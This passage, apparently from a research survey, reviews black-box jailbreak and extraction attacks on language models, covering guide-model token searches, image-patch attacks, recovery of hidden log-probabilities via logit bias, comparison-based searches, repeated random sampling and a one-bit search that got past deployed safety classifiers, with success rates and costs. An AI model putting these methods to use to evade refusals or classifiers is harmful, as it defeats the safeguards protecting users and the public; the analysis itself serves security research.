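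A guide model can be useful even if attacks prepared on it alone wouldn't transfer. In the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Hayase and colleagues used Mistral 7B, an open model without safety training, to filter thousands of candidates down to a few dozen per step. An attack prepared on Mistral 7B alone would not have been optimized to overcome refusals, because the model wasn't trained to refuse. But Mistral 7B still provided useful information about which swaps made a given text more likely.

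Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much a guide adds to random search. They gave each attack up to 25,000 API queries per request, including the extra queries needed to calculate the loss. On Llama-2-7B, the attack guided by Vicuna-7B obtained clearly harmful answers to 48% of 50 requests, compared with 26% for random search. They also trained the guide on the target's replies during the attack to make it more like the target. This lowered the success rate from 48% to 42% on Llama-2 and raised it from 78% to 84% and from 70% to 74% on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each change amounts to only two or three of the 50 requests, so it could easily be due to chance.

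Some targets have no obvious surrogate, and queries alone may then be enough. Hayase and colleagues attacked OpenAI's moderation service, a safety classifier that returned a score for each category of harm, without using a surrogate. After 2,000 API requests of up to 32 texts each, they found a single suffix that kept the classifier from flagging 99.2% of the harmful strings held out from the optimization. About a third of the strings in the full set passed without any suffix.

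### Images as a way into language models

Many language models also accept images, and the estimators from the previous section apply directly to pixel values. The attacker pairs a harmful request with an image and adjusts the image until the model is likely to comply.

*Zer0-Jack* (Chen, Wang and Wei, 2024) did this with mirrored pairs, updating one square patch of the image at a time. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a patch contains about 2% of the pixel values. The table shows success rates for 100 harmful requests to three open-weight models. The transferred images came from a gradient attack on a surrogate model.

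| Target | Without gradients | With gradients | Transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 95% | 93% | 13% |
| LLaVA1.5 | 90% | 91% | 0% |
| INF-MLLM1 | 88% | 86% | 1% |

Chen and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. A jailbreak text from earlier work succeeded on 30% of requests by itself, 18% when paired with an ordinary image, and 69% when paired with an optimized one.

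When Chen and colleagues let both attacks update the image patch by patch, the one with gradients did better. The gradient seems to make no difference in the table because that table's attack with gradients updated the whole image at once. Chen and colleagues explain that patches help by reducing noise in the estimated gradient, but patches also helped the attack that used an exact gradient, which has no such noise, and this casts some doubt on their explanation.

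The number of queries is unclear because it depends on what counts as an iteration. Chen and colleagues report an average of 55 iterations per image for their attack and 40 to 50 for the gradient-based attack. Each patch update takes two measurements of the loss, and a 224 by 224 image has 49 patches. If an iteration is a pass over the whole image, 55 iterations take about 5,400 measurements, but if it is an update of one patch, they take only 110.

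*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) reports a clearer disadvantage from losing the gradient. Its method also used mirrored pairs, but it changed the whole image at once and searched for a single image that would work with many different requests. Human judges rated the attack successful on 83% of 100 test requests for InstructBLIP, 73% for LLaVA and 60% for MiniGPT-4. The method needed 50,000 iterations to become about as effective as a gradient-based attack, which needed 5,000, and the search took roughly six to eight times as long. At two measurements per iteration, that would be 100,000 forward passes, although the paper elsewhere gives the total budget as 50,000.

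A factor of ten is more than the 40% that Hayase and colleagues found for text, as one would expect if gradients are more informative for images. It is still far smaller than the number of pixel values in a typical input, about 150,000. The factor is only approximate because the attack didn't improve steadily. In one series of runs with a smaller step size, the share of toxic replies from MiniGPT-4 was 54% after 10,000 iterations and 47% after 40,000.

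The gradient also helped more when the image had to stay close to the original. On MiniGPT-4 with tightly limited changes, the attack with gradients usually matched or beat the one without, by up to 23 percentage points in one category of harm. With looser limits, the attack without gradients sometimes did better, possibly because a loose limit allows many images that work, so even a noisy search will find one.

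The two papers disagree about transfer. Guan and colleagues optimized an image on MiniGPT-4 and tested it on other models. InstructBLIP's replies were toxic 64% of the time and LLaVA's 62%, practically the same as with images optimized on those models directly. Images optimized on the other two models and tested on MiniGPT-4 did worse than images optimized on MiniGPT-4 itself, at 47% and 48% compared with 54%.

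In *Zer0-Jack*, by contrast, images from a gradient attack on a surrogate almost never worked. Chen and colleagues' own images transferred better. On another benchmark, images optimized on MiniGPT-4 succeeded about 54% of the time on LLaVA1.5 and 55% on INF-MLLM1, but searching directly on each of those models succeeded 96% of the time. Transfer success seems to depend on the attack, the pair of models and what counts as success, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

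### Reinforcement learning, search and people

GCG isn't the only way to attack a language model, and several of the alternatives never use the target's gradient. In their tests of 12 published defences, Nasr and colleagues compared gradient methods in general terms with three others, which they recommend instead:

- In reinforcement learning, a language model that the attacker controls proposes prompts and receives a score for each, and training makes it more likely to propose prompts like the ones that scored well. This uses gradients, but only those of the attacker's own model.
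- In their version of search, a language model suggests variations on the most successful prompts so far, and the best of these go into the next round.
- In human red-teaming, people try to break the defence by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

Nasr and colleagues describe existing automated attacks on language models, including GCG, as slow, expensive and hard to tune, and write that expert humans routinely outperform them. They consider gradient attacks unreliable partly because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour.

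Their results show that attacks can be strong without gradients. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to stop a model from following instructions hidden in the material it processes. Ready-made attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search method succeeded more than 95% of the time. The human participants succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

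But these experiments don't rank the methods, because Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and didn't run every method against every defence. Where they reported both reinforcement learning and a gradient method, on a defence called RPO, the success rates were nearly equal, at 98% and 96%. Their verdict on gradients is best read as the opinion of experienced attackers, several of whom, including Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, had also worked on the 2024 attacks described above.

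All three alternatives can run on queries, so it matters little to an API user which is best. Reinforcement learning and search need some way to score the target's replies, but another model can do this by reading the text.

### How strong is GCG as a white-box attack?

Someone who has a model's weights can also run every query-only attack, so white-box access can't be worse than black-box access. White-box access may be much better than the comparisons with GCG suggest, since a gradient-free attack might match GCG only because GCG uses gradients poorly.

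GCG is probably an easy baseline to beat. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it on three open-weight models and had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were harmful. The success rate was 62.6% on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to size, though the models come from three different companies and differ in many other ways. They also used only about 20,000 loss measurements per run, compared with the standard 256,000.

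More recent gradient attacks do much better than GCG. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 existing attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget per test. The agents, which mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote, tested and revised new algorithms without human help.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents hadn't seen, the best existing algorithm got the classifier to pass 47.5%. The best new algorithms from two independent runs reached 75% and 80%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GCG's 4.0%, which came from a different task, but they make it hard to argue that gradient attacks stop working at 20 billion parameters.

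The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. The best new algorithm succeeded against it in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm, even though the agents had developed the new one on smaller, unrelated models.

It is less clear how much of this progress depends on gradients. The agents could compute gradients throughout, and their new algorithms outperformed every method in the library they started from, including the gradient-free ones. But most of the gains came from combining parts of existing algorithms and tuning their settings, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise improved several GCG-based attacks by running many short searches and continuing only the promising ones, which raised success rates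 and took less time.

A random search could use several of these ideas too. In 2024, better search methods helped attacks with and without gradients, and the attack that kept its gradients stayed ahead by a modest margin. Gradients may give the 2026 algorithms a similar advantage, or a larger one because the rest of the search now wastes less of the information in them. Finding out would require repeating Hayase and colleagues' test on the new algorithms, running each with and without its gradient.

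## How much protection comes from hiding log-probabilities and reasoning?

A search without gradients still has to measure the loss. In most of the text experiments described so far, researchers calculated the loss from log-probabilities, which a provider can stop returning. Withholding them is a form of output truncation, which means returning less than the model computes. Another form is returning an answer without the reasoning that led to it.

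Truncation only works if users can't recover the missing values another way. In early 2024, a seemingly harmless setting let them do so.

### How a logit bias exposed hidden values

OpenAI's API then returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens. It also let users set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. Developers use this to ban a word or steer the model towards a few answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, showed that users could combine the two features to recover every hidden log-probability.

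In the earlier example with four possible next words, an API that returns only the top two log-probabilities hides the value for "that". The user can recover it by repeating the request with a bias of 3 on "that", which raises its logit from −0.5 to 2.5 and puts it at the top. The API now returns −0.45 for "that" and −1.75 for "all". The softmax subtracts the same constant from both logits, so they also differ by 1.30. Removing the bias gives the original difference, 1.30 − 3 = −1.70. The original reply gave −0.82 for "all", so the log-probability of "that" was −0.82 − 1.70 = −2.52, which matches the hidden value apart from rounding.

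When five tokens are visible, the attacker uses one as the reference and learns four hidden values per query. Finding the probability that the model starts its reply with one particular word takes at most two queries.

Carlini and colleagues also tested stricter APIs:

| What the API allows | Queries per hidden value |
|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities and a free choice of bias | 0.25 |
| Top log-probability only, and a bias of either 0 or −1 | 1 |
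| No log-probabilities, but a free choice of bias | 3.7 |

The middle row works because lowering one token's logit makes all the others slightly more likely. A bias of −1 on "that" raises the probability of "all" from 0.443 to 0.467, so the probability of "that" must have been about 0.08. This method is less precise than the others because it relies on such small changes. In the last row, the user finds the bias a token needs to become the top choice. For "that", it is just over 1.7, which is again the gap between the logits of "all" and "that".

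Hiding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias made the attack about 15 times as expensive but didn't stop it. All the attacks in the paper need the bias.

### What the researchers recovered

The recovered logits also revealed some of the model's weights. The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The width, h, is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, the width is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

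Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same h columns of W. If the width were 2 in the four-word example, the logits for a third prompt would usually be a mixture of the logits for the first two. An attacker can find the width by collecting logits for many random prompts and counting the independent lists. The same data also give W, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

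Carlini and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's production models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they found were correct and asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
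| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues report no immediate practical consequences of knowing this layer, and they see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one, because the layers below are not simple matrix multiplications. The last layer is also little help in computing gradients, since it allows only one more step of backpropagation. The recovered log-probabilities are more useful to an attacker than the recovered weights, because a query-only search needs log-probabilities.

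Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already closed a similar gap in 2023, when it stopped users from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the output. That combination had revealed log-probabilities for every prompt token.

### What the main APIs return in late 2026

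Since then, the largest providers have gone much further, at least for their strongest models.

- **OpenAI.** The API reference, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, still lists up to 20 log-probabilities per position and a logit bias between −100 and 100, but warns that support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out the log-probability options whenever reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning off, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can.
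- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probabilities and logit bias among the options that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores. On newer models it also rejects any temperature below 1, so users can't make the replies less random.
- **Google.** Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained how to use log-probabilities, but developers later reported losing them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer posted an error message that the model didn't support them. These are forum posts about Gemini 3 models, so they are weaker evidence than documentation and may not apply to Gemini 4.

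Many models now write a long chain of reasoning steps before they answer, and API users have also lost access to some of this text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's newer models return no reasoning text by default, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Users can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the original. Several of these models may also refuse requests to include their reasoning in the answer.

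OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, its guide for the GPT-5.5 generation, describes an optional summary of the reasoning and an exact count of reasoning tokens. An earlier OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries, and Anthropic's guide mentions preventing misuse. The length of the hidden reasoning and the time it takes can still reveal something about it, as *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) points out.

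### What text-only access costs an attacker

Estimating a reply's probability by counting how often it appears takes many queries when the reply is rare. A reply with probability p first appears after 1/p queries on average, and about 3/p queries give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A search needs more than this, because it has to tell whether a change to the input made the reply more likely. Suppose the change raises the probability by a tenth, and the attacker wants that increase to be twice the standard error of the measured difference. The number of queries for each of the two inputs is then about

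n = 4 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)², where q = 1.1p.

| Probability of the reply | Queries to see it once, on average | Queries per input to detect a 10% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 2.3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 83,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 8.4 million |

With log-probabilities, one query per input would be enough in every row. Counting replies is practical when the wanted reply is already common, but at the start of an attack it is usually very rare. Almost every candidate input then produces the same refusal, so the replies don't show which candidates are getting closer.

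Restricting log-probabilities protects models that reason before answering less than it protects models that answer directly. The reasoning differs from one run to the next, and the probability of each answer token depends on it. Even if the API returned log-probabilities for the answer, an attacker would have to average them over many runs to learn how well an input works.

An attacker can also avoid measuring such small probabilities. A good starting point can make the reply the attacker wants appear often enough to be counted, and a separate model can score how close each refusal comes to compliance, as in the search and reinforcement learning attacks described earlier. The target model itself can also provide the score.

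### Asking the model which input is better

In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) first tried asking a model to state its confidence as a number. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model that accepts images, increasingly altered photographs and asked how confident it was that each contained a dog. Nearly all the replies were 0, 5 or 95, so they did not show small improvements.

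Asking the model to compare two images worked much better. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers against the model's actual logits. When the model wrongly preferred the new image, the two images' logits were nearly equal, so the mistake did little harm. More often it wrongly rejected an improvement, which slows a search but doesn't send it in the wrong direction. One comparison can reveal a difference that would take thousands of samples to measure, because the model processes both inputs at once. In theory, optimization with comparisons can also converge at the same rate as optimization with noisy values.

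The attack is a random search. It changes a random square of the image, prompts the target model to choose the version less likely to show the object, and keeps that version. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 57 photographs that every target model had recognized correctly, with up to 1,000 queries per photograph. An attack succeeded if the model then answered that the photograph did not contain the object.

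They compared this with two other attacks. The transfer attack altered the photographs using three open image models as surrogates, and the combined attack started from the transferred image and improved it through comparisons. They also ran the random search with log-probabilities where the model provided them. The table shows success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

| Target | Comparisons only | Transfer only | Transfer, then comparisons | Log-probabilities only |
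|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5% | 67% | 67% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47% | 75% | 77% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26% | 58% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28% | 63% | 70% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 93% | 95% | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 72% | 81% | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 46% | 35% | 60% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14% | 49% | 56% | not available |
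| Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 32% | 65% | not available |

On its own, the comparison attack beat the transfer attack only on Claude Haiku 3.5. It was more useful as a second step after the transfer attack. On Claude Opus 4, where transferred images worked poorly, adding the comparison attack doubled the success rate.

Hiding log-probabilities gave some protection. On GPT-4o mini, for example, an attacker without a surrogate succeeded 88% of the time with log-probabilities and 51% with comparisons. For an attacker who started from a transferred image, the rate fell only from 98% to 95%. The drop was larger on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 93% to 77%. On the larger Llama model, log-probabilities did worse than comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain why.

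Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. The Qwen results support this: attack success rose from 5% to 47% with model size, and the smallest model always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the order. When the attack used log-probabilities, the largest Qwen model was the hardest of the three to attack, so it was probably just better at answering the attacker's question rather than more fragile in general.

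The evidence from the other families is weak or points the other way. The two Llama models' results differ by one photograph. Claude Haiku 3.5 was easier to attack than the more capable Claude Opus 4, and GPT-4o mini was easier than GPT-5 mini. It seems that a model must be good enough to compare the two inputs, but beyond that point other differences matter more than size.

The alterations were also larger than the paper's word "imperceptible" suggests, since each colour value could change by up to an eighth of its range. In one example, the target model's explanation of its choice described a purple square covering part of the fish. Some of the attacks may therefore have succeeded by hiding the object, which would make a person less certain too.

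The same method worked on text, including for jailbreaks, and often did about as well as a search with log-probabilities. It fails when the model refuses to make the comparison, as GPT-4o mini consistently did for jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such questions. That would be hard without side effects, since people have many ordinary reasons to ask which of two texts or pictures fits a description better.

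### Measuring disclosure in bits

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measured how much each kind of output helps an attacker. They used three tasks: extracting a hidden system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's text), jailbreaking a model, and recovering articles that a model had supposedly unlearned.

The seven models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with logits, the answer with reasoning, or all three. Two of the attack methods adapted to the model's replies, and one only paraphrased the request repeatedly. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries.

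Attacks took about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with visible reasoning. The paraphrasing attack didn't benefit from logits because it didn't use the extra information. These results suggest that hiding logits and reasoning can make an adaptive attack need ten or more times as many queries.

The exact figures deserve less trust, for several reasons:

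- It is unclear what counts as a query. One of the methods is described as testing every candidate token at each position, and without logits it has to estimate each likelihood by sampling. If the candidates were the whole vocabulary, a single position would exceed the cap many times over.
- The paper doesn't explain how it treats attacks that reached the cap. If it counted them as 2,000 queries, the average for answers alone is too low.
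- GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models produced reasoning only because the researchers told them to think step by step. If the other conditions left out this instruction, the models may also have behaved differently, and the saving would not be due to disclosure alone.
- The experiments compared full reasoning with none. Providers now mostly offer summaries, which the experiments did not cover.

A better attack can also reduce the number of queries needed. Zhang and colleagues' text-only attacks needed between 5 and 450 queries on average, depending on the task and model. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but text-only attacks clearly don't always need a thousand queries.

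### Does the bound hold?

Kaneko and Baldwin do claim a minimum. They describe an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden fact T from replies Z. The mutual information I, measured in bits, is the amount by which one reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T on average. To be wrong with probability of at most ε, they argue, any attacker needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. If this were right, a provider could measure I and work out how many queries it can safely allow.

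The formula is wrong even in a simple case. Suppose T is equally likely to be yes or no, and every reply reveals it with certainty. Then I is one bit, and one query is enough to reduce the error to zero, but the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for ε = 0.001.

The mistake is in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, which relates the attacker's error to the remaining uncertainty. Write H(T) for the uncertainty at the start, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no fact. After N queries at least H(T) − N·I remains. An attacker who is wrong with probability ε can have at most h(ε) left, where

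h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

So the inequality gives

N ≥ (H(T) − h(ε)) / I,

which never exceeds 1/I for a yes-or-no fact, however small ε is. The proof goes on to replace h(ε) with the larger quantity log₂(1/ε). That would weaken the bound to (H(T) − log₂(1/ε)) / I, which is negative for small ε and so rules out nothing. The paper instead concludes that N·I must be at least log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow.

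A rate of log(1/ε) does appear in a related problem, sequential testing, where someone collects noisy evidence until one of two explanations is sufficiently likely. Suppose each reply is correct 60% of the time. The attacker can keep asking until one answer leads the other by 18 replies, when the odds in its favor are 1.5¹⁸, or about 1,500 to 1. The true answer's lead grows by 0.2 per query on average, so this takes about 90 queries.

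In this example, I is 0.029 bits. For ε = 0.001, the corrected bound gives a minimum of 34 queries, which is consistent with the 90 the attacker actually needs. The paper's formula gives a minimum of 343, nearly four times the number needed.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, is the right quantity for sequential testing. It measures how far one reply shifts the log-odds towards the truth on average. In the example, D is 0.117 bits, four times I, and log₂(1/ε)/D is about 85. The figure of 90 is slightly higher because the lead has to be a whole number. The paper's proof that an attacker can reach its bound treats D and I as the same quantity. Because I is smaller than D, log₂(1/ε)/I is roughly an upper limit on the number of queries a good attacker needs in this problem. A provider that used it as a lower limit would allow too many queries.

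For a longer secret, such as a system prompt with K equally likely versions, the paper also derives a bound of ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I. This one is sound, but it depends mainly on the size of the secret and very little on ε.

A deeper problem with applying any of this to jailbreaks is that the mutual information between a reply and the success of the current attempt doesn't measure how much the reply reveals about which input to try next. In the experiments, T is whether the attack succeeded, which the attacker can usually tell from the reply. The difficulty is finding an input that succeeds, and for that the attacker needs information about what to try next. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate inputs works. Each reply shows with certainty whether that candidate was the right one, yet trying them in random order takes 500,000 queries on average. If each reply also revealed which half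 of the remaining candidates contained the right one, 20 queries would be enough.

Kaneko and Baldwin's measurements don't depend on the proof. Across the seven models, doubling the estimated information per query roughly halved the number of queries that adaptive attacks needed. This pattern is useful if it holds for other attacks and newer models, but it only describes how particular attacks performed, and a better one could need fewer queries.

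### What honest users lose

Truncation hides values from every API user, including many who have good uses for them. A developer who sorts messages with a language model can read its confidence from the log-probabilities and send doubtful cases to a person. Carlini and colleagues list published work that uses logit bias to restrict a model's output to allowed forms or to imitate fine-tuning. They suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would stop their attack but preserve only some of these uses. Adding noise to the logits would also stop the attack, but it would make the logits less useful to everyone.

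Unreliable access to log-probabilities also causes problems for developers. The developer who posted about Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro was running a classifier that used log-probabilities, which stopped working from one day to the next. Another, in *Get logprobs at output token level*, reached a daily limit after three requests. A third, in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, described almost a year of intermittent access as Google changed its models and software.

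Hiding log-probabilities may hurt auditors more than attackers. An attacker can stop after one success, while an auditor usually wants to know how often a model fails. An auditor who sees only text needs about 30,000 replies without a failure, for each kind of request, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If the failure is a particular word or short phrase, log-probabilities would give its probability from a single request.

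Hidden reasoning also makes auditing harder, because an auditor can't check whether a summary leaves out something important. Developers have the same problem when they try to find out why a model made a mistake, and they pay for all the reasoning tokens, including those they can't see.

Providers could give trusted users more access than they give the public. Anthropic's older guide *使用擴展思考進行構建* ("Building with extended thinking") told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact the sales team, and described such cases as rare. Researchers can also use open-weight models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the full reasoning of its two open models as meant for analysis and safety research, and advises developers not to show it to end users. But findings from these models may not hold for the stronger ones that OpenAI offers only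 through its API.

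## How many queries and how much money does a black-box attack take?

Published black-box attacks have cost from a few cents to more than a thousand dollars. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers count as a success, since getting one harmful reply costs much less than finding an attack that works on many requests.

In 2024, Hayase and colleagues paid $80 for their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, or about 14 cents for each of the 574 target strings. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used repeated random sampling, sending the same harmful request with small random changes until the model complied. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared eleven attacks under equal query budgets. Several were guided searches, in which a second language model, the attacker model, revises the prompt based on the target's replies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*,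 Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a reusable attack by trying random combinations of known techniques.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an automated search that got past two deployed misuse classifiers. The search's only feedback was whether each input was blocked. It took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 against one classifier, and took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210 against the other. The accounts used were exempt from bans.

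| Method | Source | Feedback | Target and date | Queries | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search with a guide model | Hayase and colleagues | Log-probabilities | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 (history) | Up to about 650 loss measurements per string | $80 for 574 strings | 79.6% at 10 cents or less each, 86.0% at 20 cents or less |
| Repeated random sampling | Hughes and colleagues | Judge's verdict on each reply | GPT-4o, 2024 (history) | Up to 100 per request | $8.66 | 49% |
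| Repeated random sampling | Hughes and colleagues | Judge's verdict on each reply | GPT-4o, 2024 (history) | Up to 10,000 per request | $866 | 89% |
| Repeated random sampling | He and colleagues | Judge's verdict on each reply | GPT-5, 2026 | Up to 20 per request | Not reported | 7% |
| Guided search (TAP) | He and colleagues | Text of the replies | GPT-5, 2026 | Up to 20 per request | Not reported | 50% |
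| Random combinations of known techniques | Timm and colleagues | Judge's verdict on each reply | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Not reported per attack | $58 per reusable attack | 63 found among 1,000 |
| Random combinations of known techniques | Timm and colleagues | Judge's verdict on each reply | Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Not reported per attack | $278 per reusable attack | 18 found among 1,000 |
| Random combinations of known techniques | Timm and colleagues | Judge's verdict on each reply | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Not reported per attack | Over $14,200 | None found |
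| One-bit search | UK AISI | Blocked or not | Two deployed classifiers, February 2026 | 660,000 and 800,000 | $330 and $210 | Got past both |

### Working out money and time

The basic arithmetic is the same for every attack:

money = queries × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

time = queries / permitted rate

Prices vary widely between models. In August 2026 the security company F5 gave prices per million output tokens of $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. If each reply has 500 tokens, the output from 10,000 queries costs $4.35 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $125 on Claude Opus 4.8. If each prompt has 1,000 tokens, the input would add $50 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens.

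The two classifier searches cost much less per query, about 0.05 and 0.03 cents. At the Opus price, 0.05 cents buys 20 output tokens, and 660,000 queries with 500-token replies would have cost $8,250 in output alone. A search that uses hundreds of thousands of queries is therefore cheap only if the provider charges very little for each one.

Rate limits depend on the provider, the model and the customer's account. At 50 requests a minute, 660,000 queries take about nine days, and at 1,000 a minute they take eleven hours, if the account isn't banned first. Reaching those rates requires sending many queries at once. This is easy in repeated sampling, where no attempt depends on another. In a guided search, each round's prompts depend on the previous round's replies, so 100 rounds of 20 seconds each take over half an hour whatever the rate limit.

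The attack also costs more when the target string is longer. Hayase and colleagues needed a separate request for each token of the target. By their formula, scoring a 20-token input against a 10-token target takes 200 input tokens and 55 output tokens, while a 20-token target takes 400 and 210. When they reran the attack on the longer strings with a longer input, the average cost rose to 41 cents per string. OpenAI has since blocked the method they used to read log-probabilities, so nobody could repeat the attack at these prices today.

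Running models other than the target adds to the cost. Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge every reply, which accounted for 95% of the total cost for the cheapest targets. The $80 that Hayase and colleagues report appears to cover only API use, not the GPU that ran their guide model.

The dollar figures for repeated sampling are hard to interpret because Hughes and colleagues, who tested 159 harmful requests, don't make clear whether the $8.66 for 100 samples covers one request or all of them. If it covers one, each sample cost 8.7 cents, which seems too high for a short exchange with GPT-4o plus a verdict. If it covers all 159, each cost 0.05 cents, which seems too low. The figures are more useful for showing how costs grow with the number of samples than for estimating the cost of a single success.

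### How success grows with repeated sampling

Repeated sampling doesn't use failed attempts to choose the next one, but it can still work well given enough attempts. When Hughes and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once, unaltered, it complied with 0.6% of them. When they sent up to 10,000 altered versions of each, the attack succeeded on 78% of the requests. Resending the unaltered requests worked much less often than sending altered ones.

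Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N samples, ASR(N), roughly follows a power law:

−log ASR(N) = a · N^(−b)

In the GPT-4o results, the left side, using natural logarithms, is 0.71 at 100 samples, 0.30 at 1,000 and 0.12 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in samples divides it by about 2.4, so b is about 0.38. If the pattern continued, 100,000 samples would bring it to about 0.05, a 95% success rate. Going from 89% to 95% would therefore take 90,000 more samples, nine times as many as it took to reach 89%.

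For a single request, though, the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The slower curve comes from averaging over requests that differ greatly in difficulty. For example, three requests with p equal to 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 have an average success rate of 37% after 100 samples each, 55% after 1,000 and 70% after 10,000. The easy request succeeds early, so most of the later samples go to the hard ones.

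This also explains why extrapolation can fail. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and that the exponential behaviour other researchers saw at large N may just result from the limited number of requests in their datasets. In the example, only the hardest request is left after 10,000 samples, so from then on the curve follows that one request's exponential.

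The forecasts were fairly good over a moderate range. Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 samples, predicted the success rate at 10,000, and were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to attack.

Worse, some requests may never succeed. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a large share of requests failed on all 100 samples, while others succeeded on nearly every try. A power law predicts that every request eventually succeeds, but if a fifth of them have no chance of succeeding, the success rate can't exceed 80%. A hundred failures don't prove that a request can never succeed, because a request with a 1% chance per sample still fails 100 times in a row 37% of the time.

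### What system cards report

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. The available figures are mostly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. They show how quickly the success rate rises with repeated attempts, but not what a jailbreak costs.

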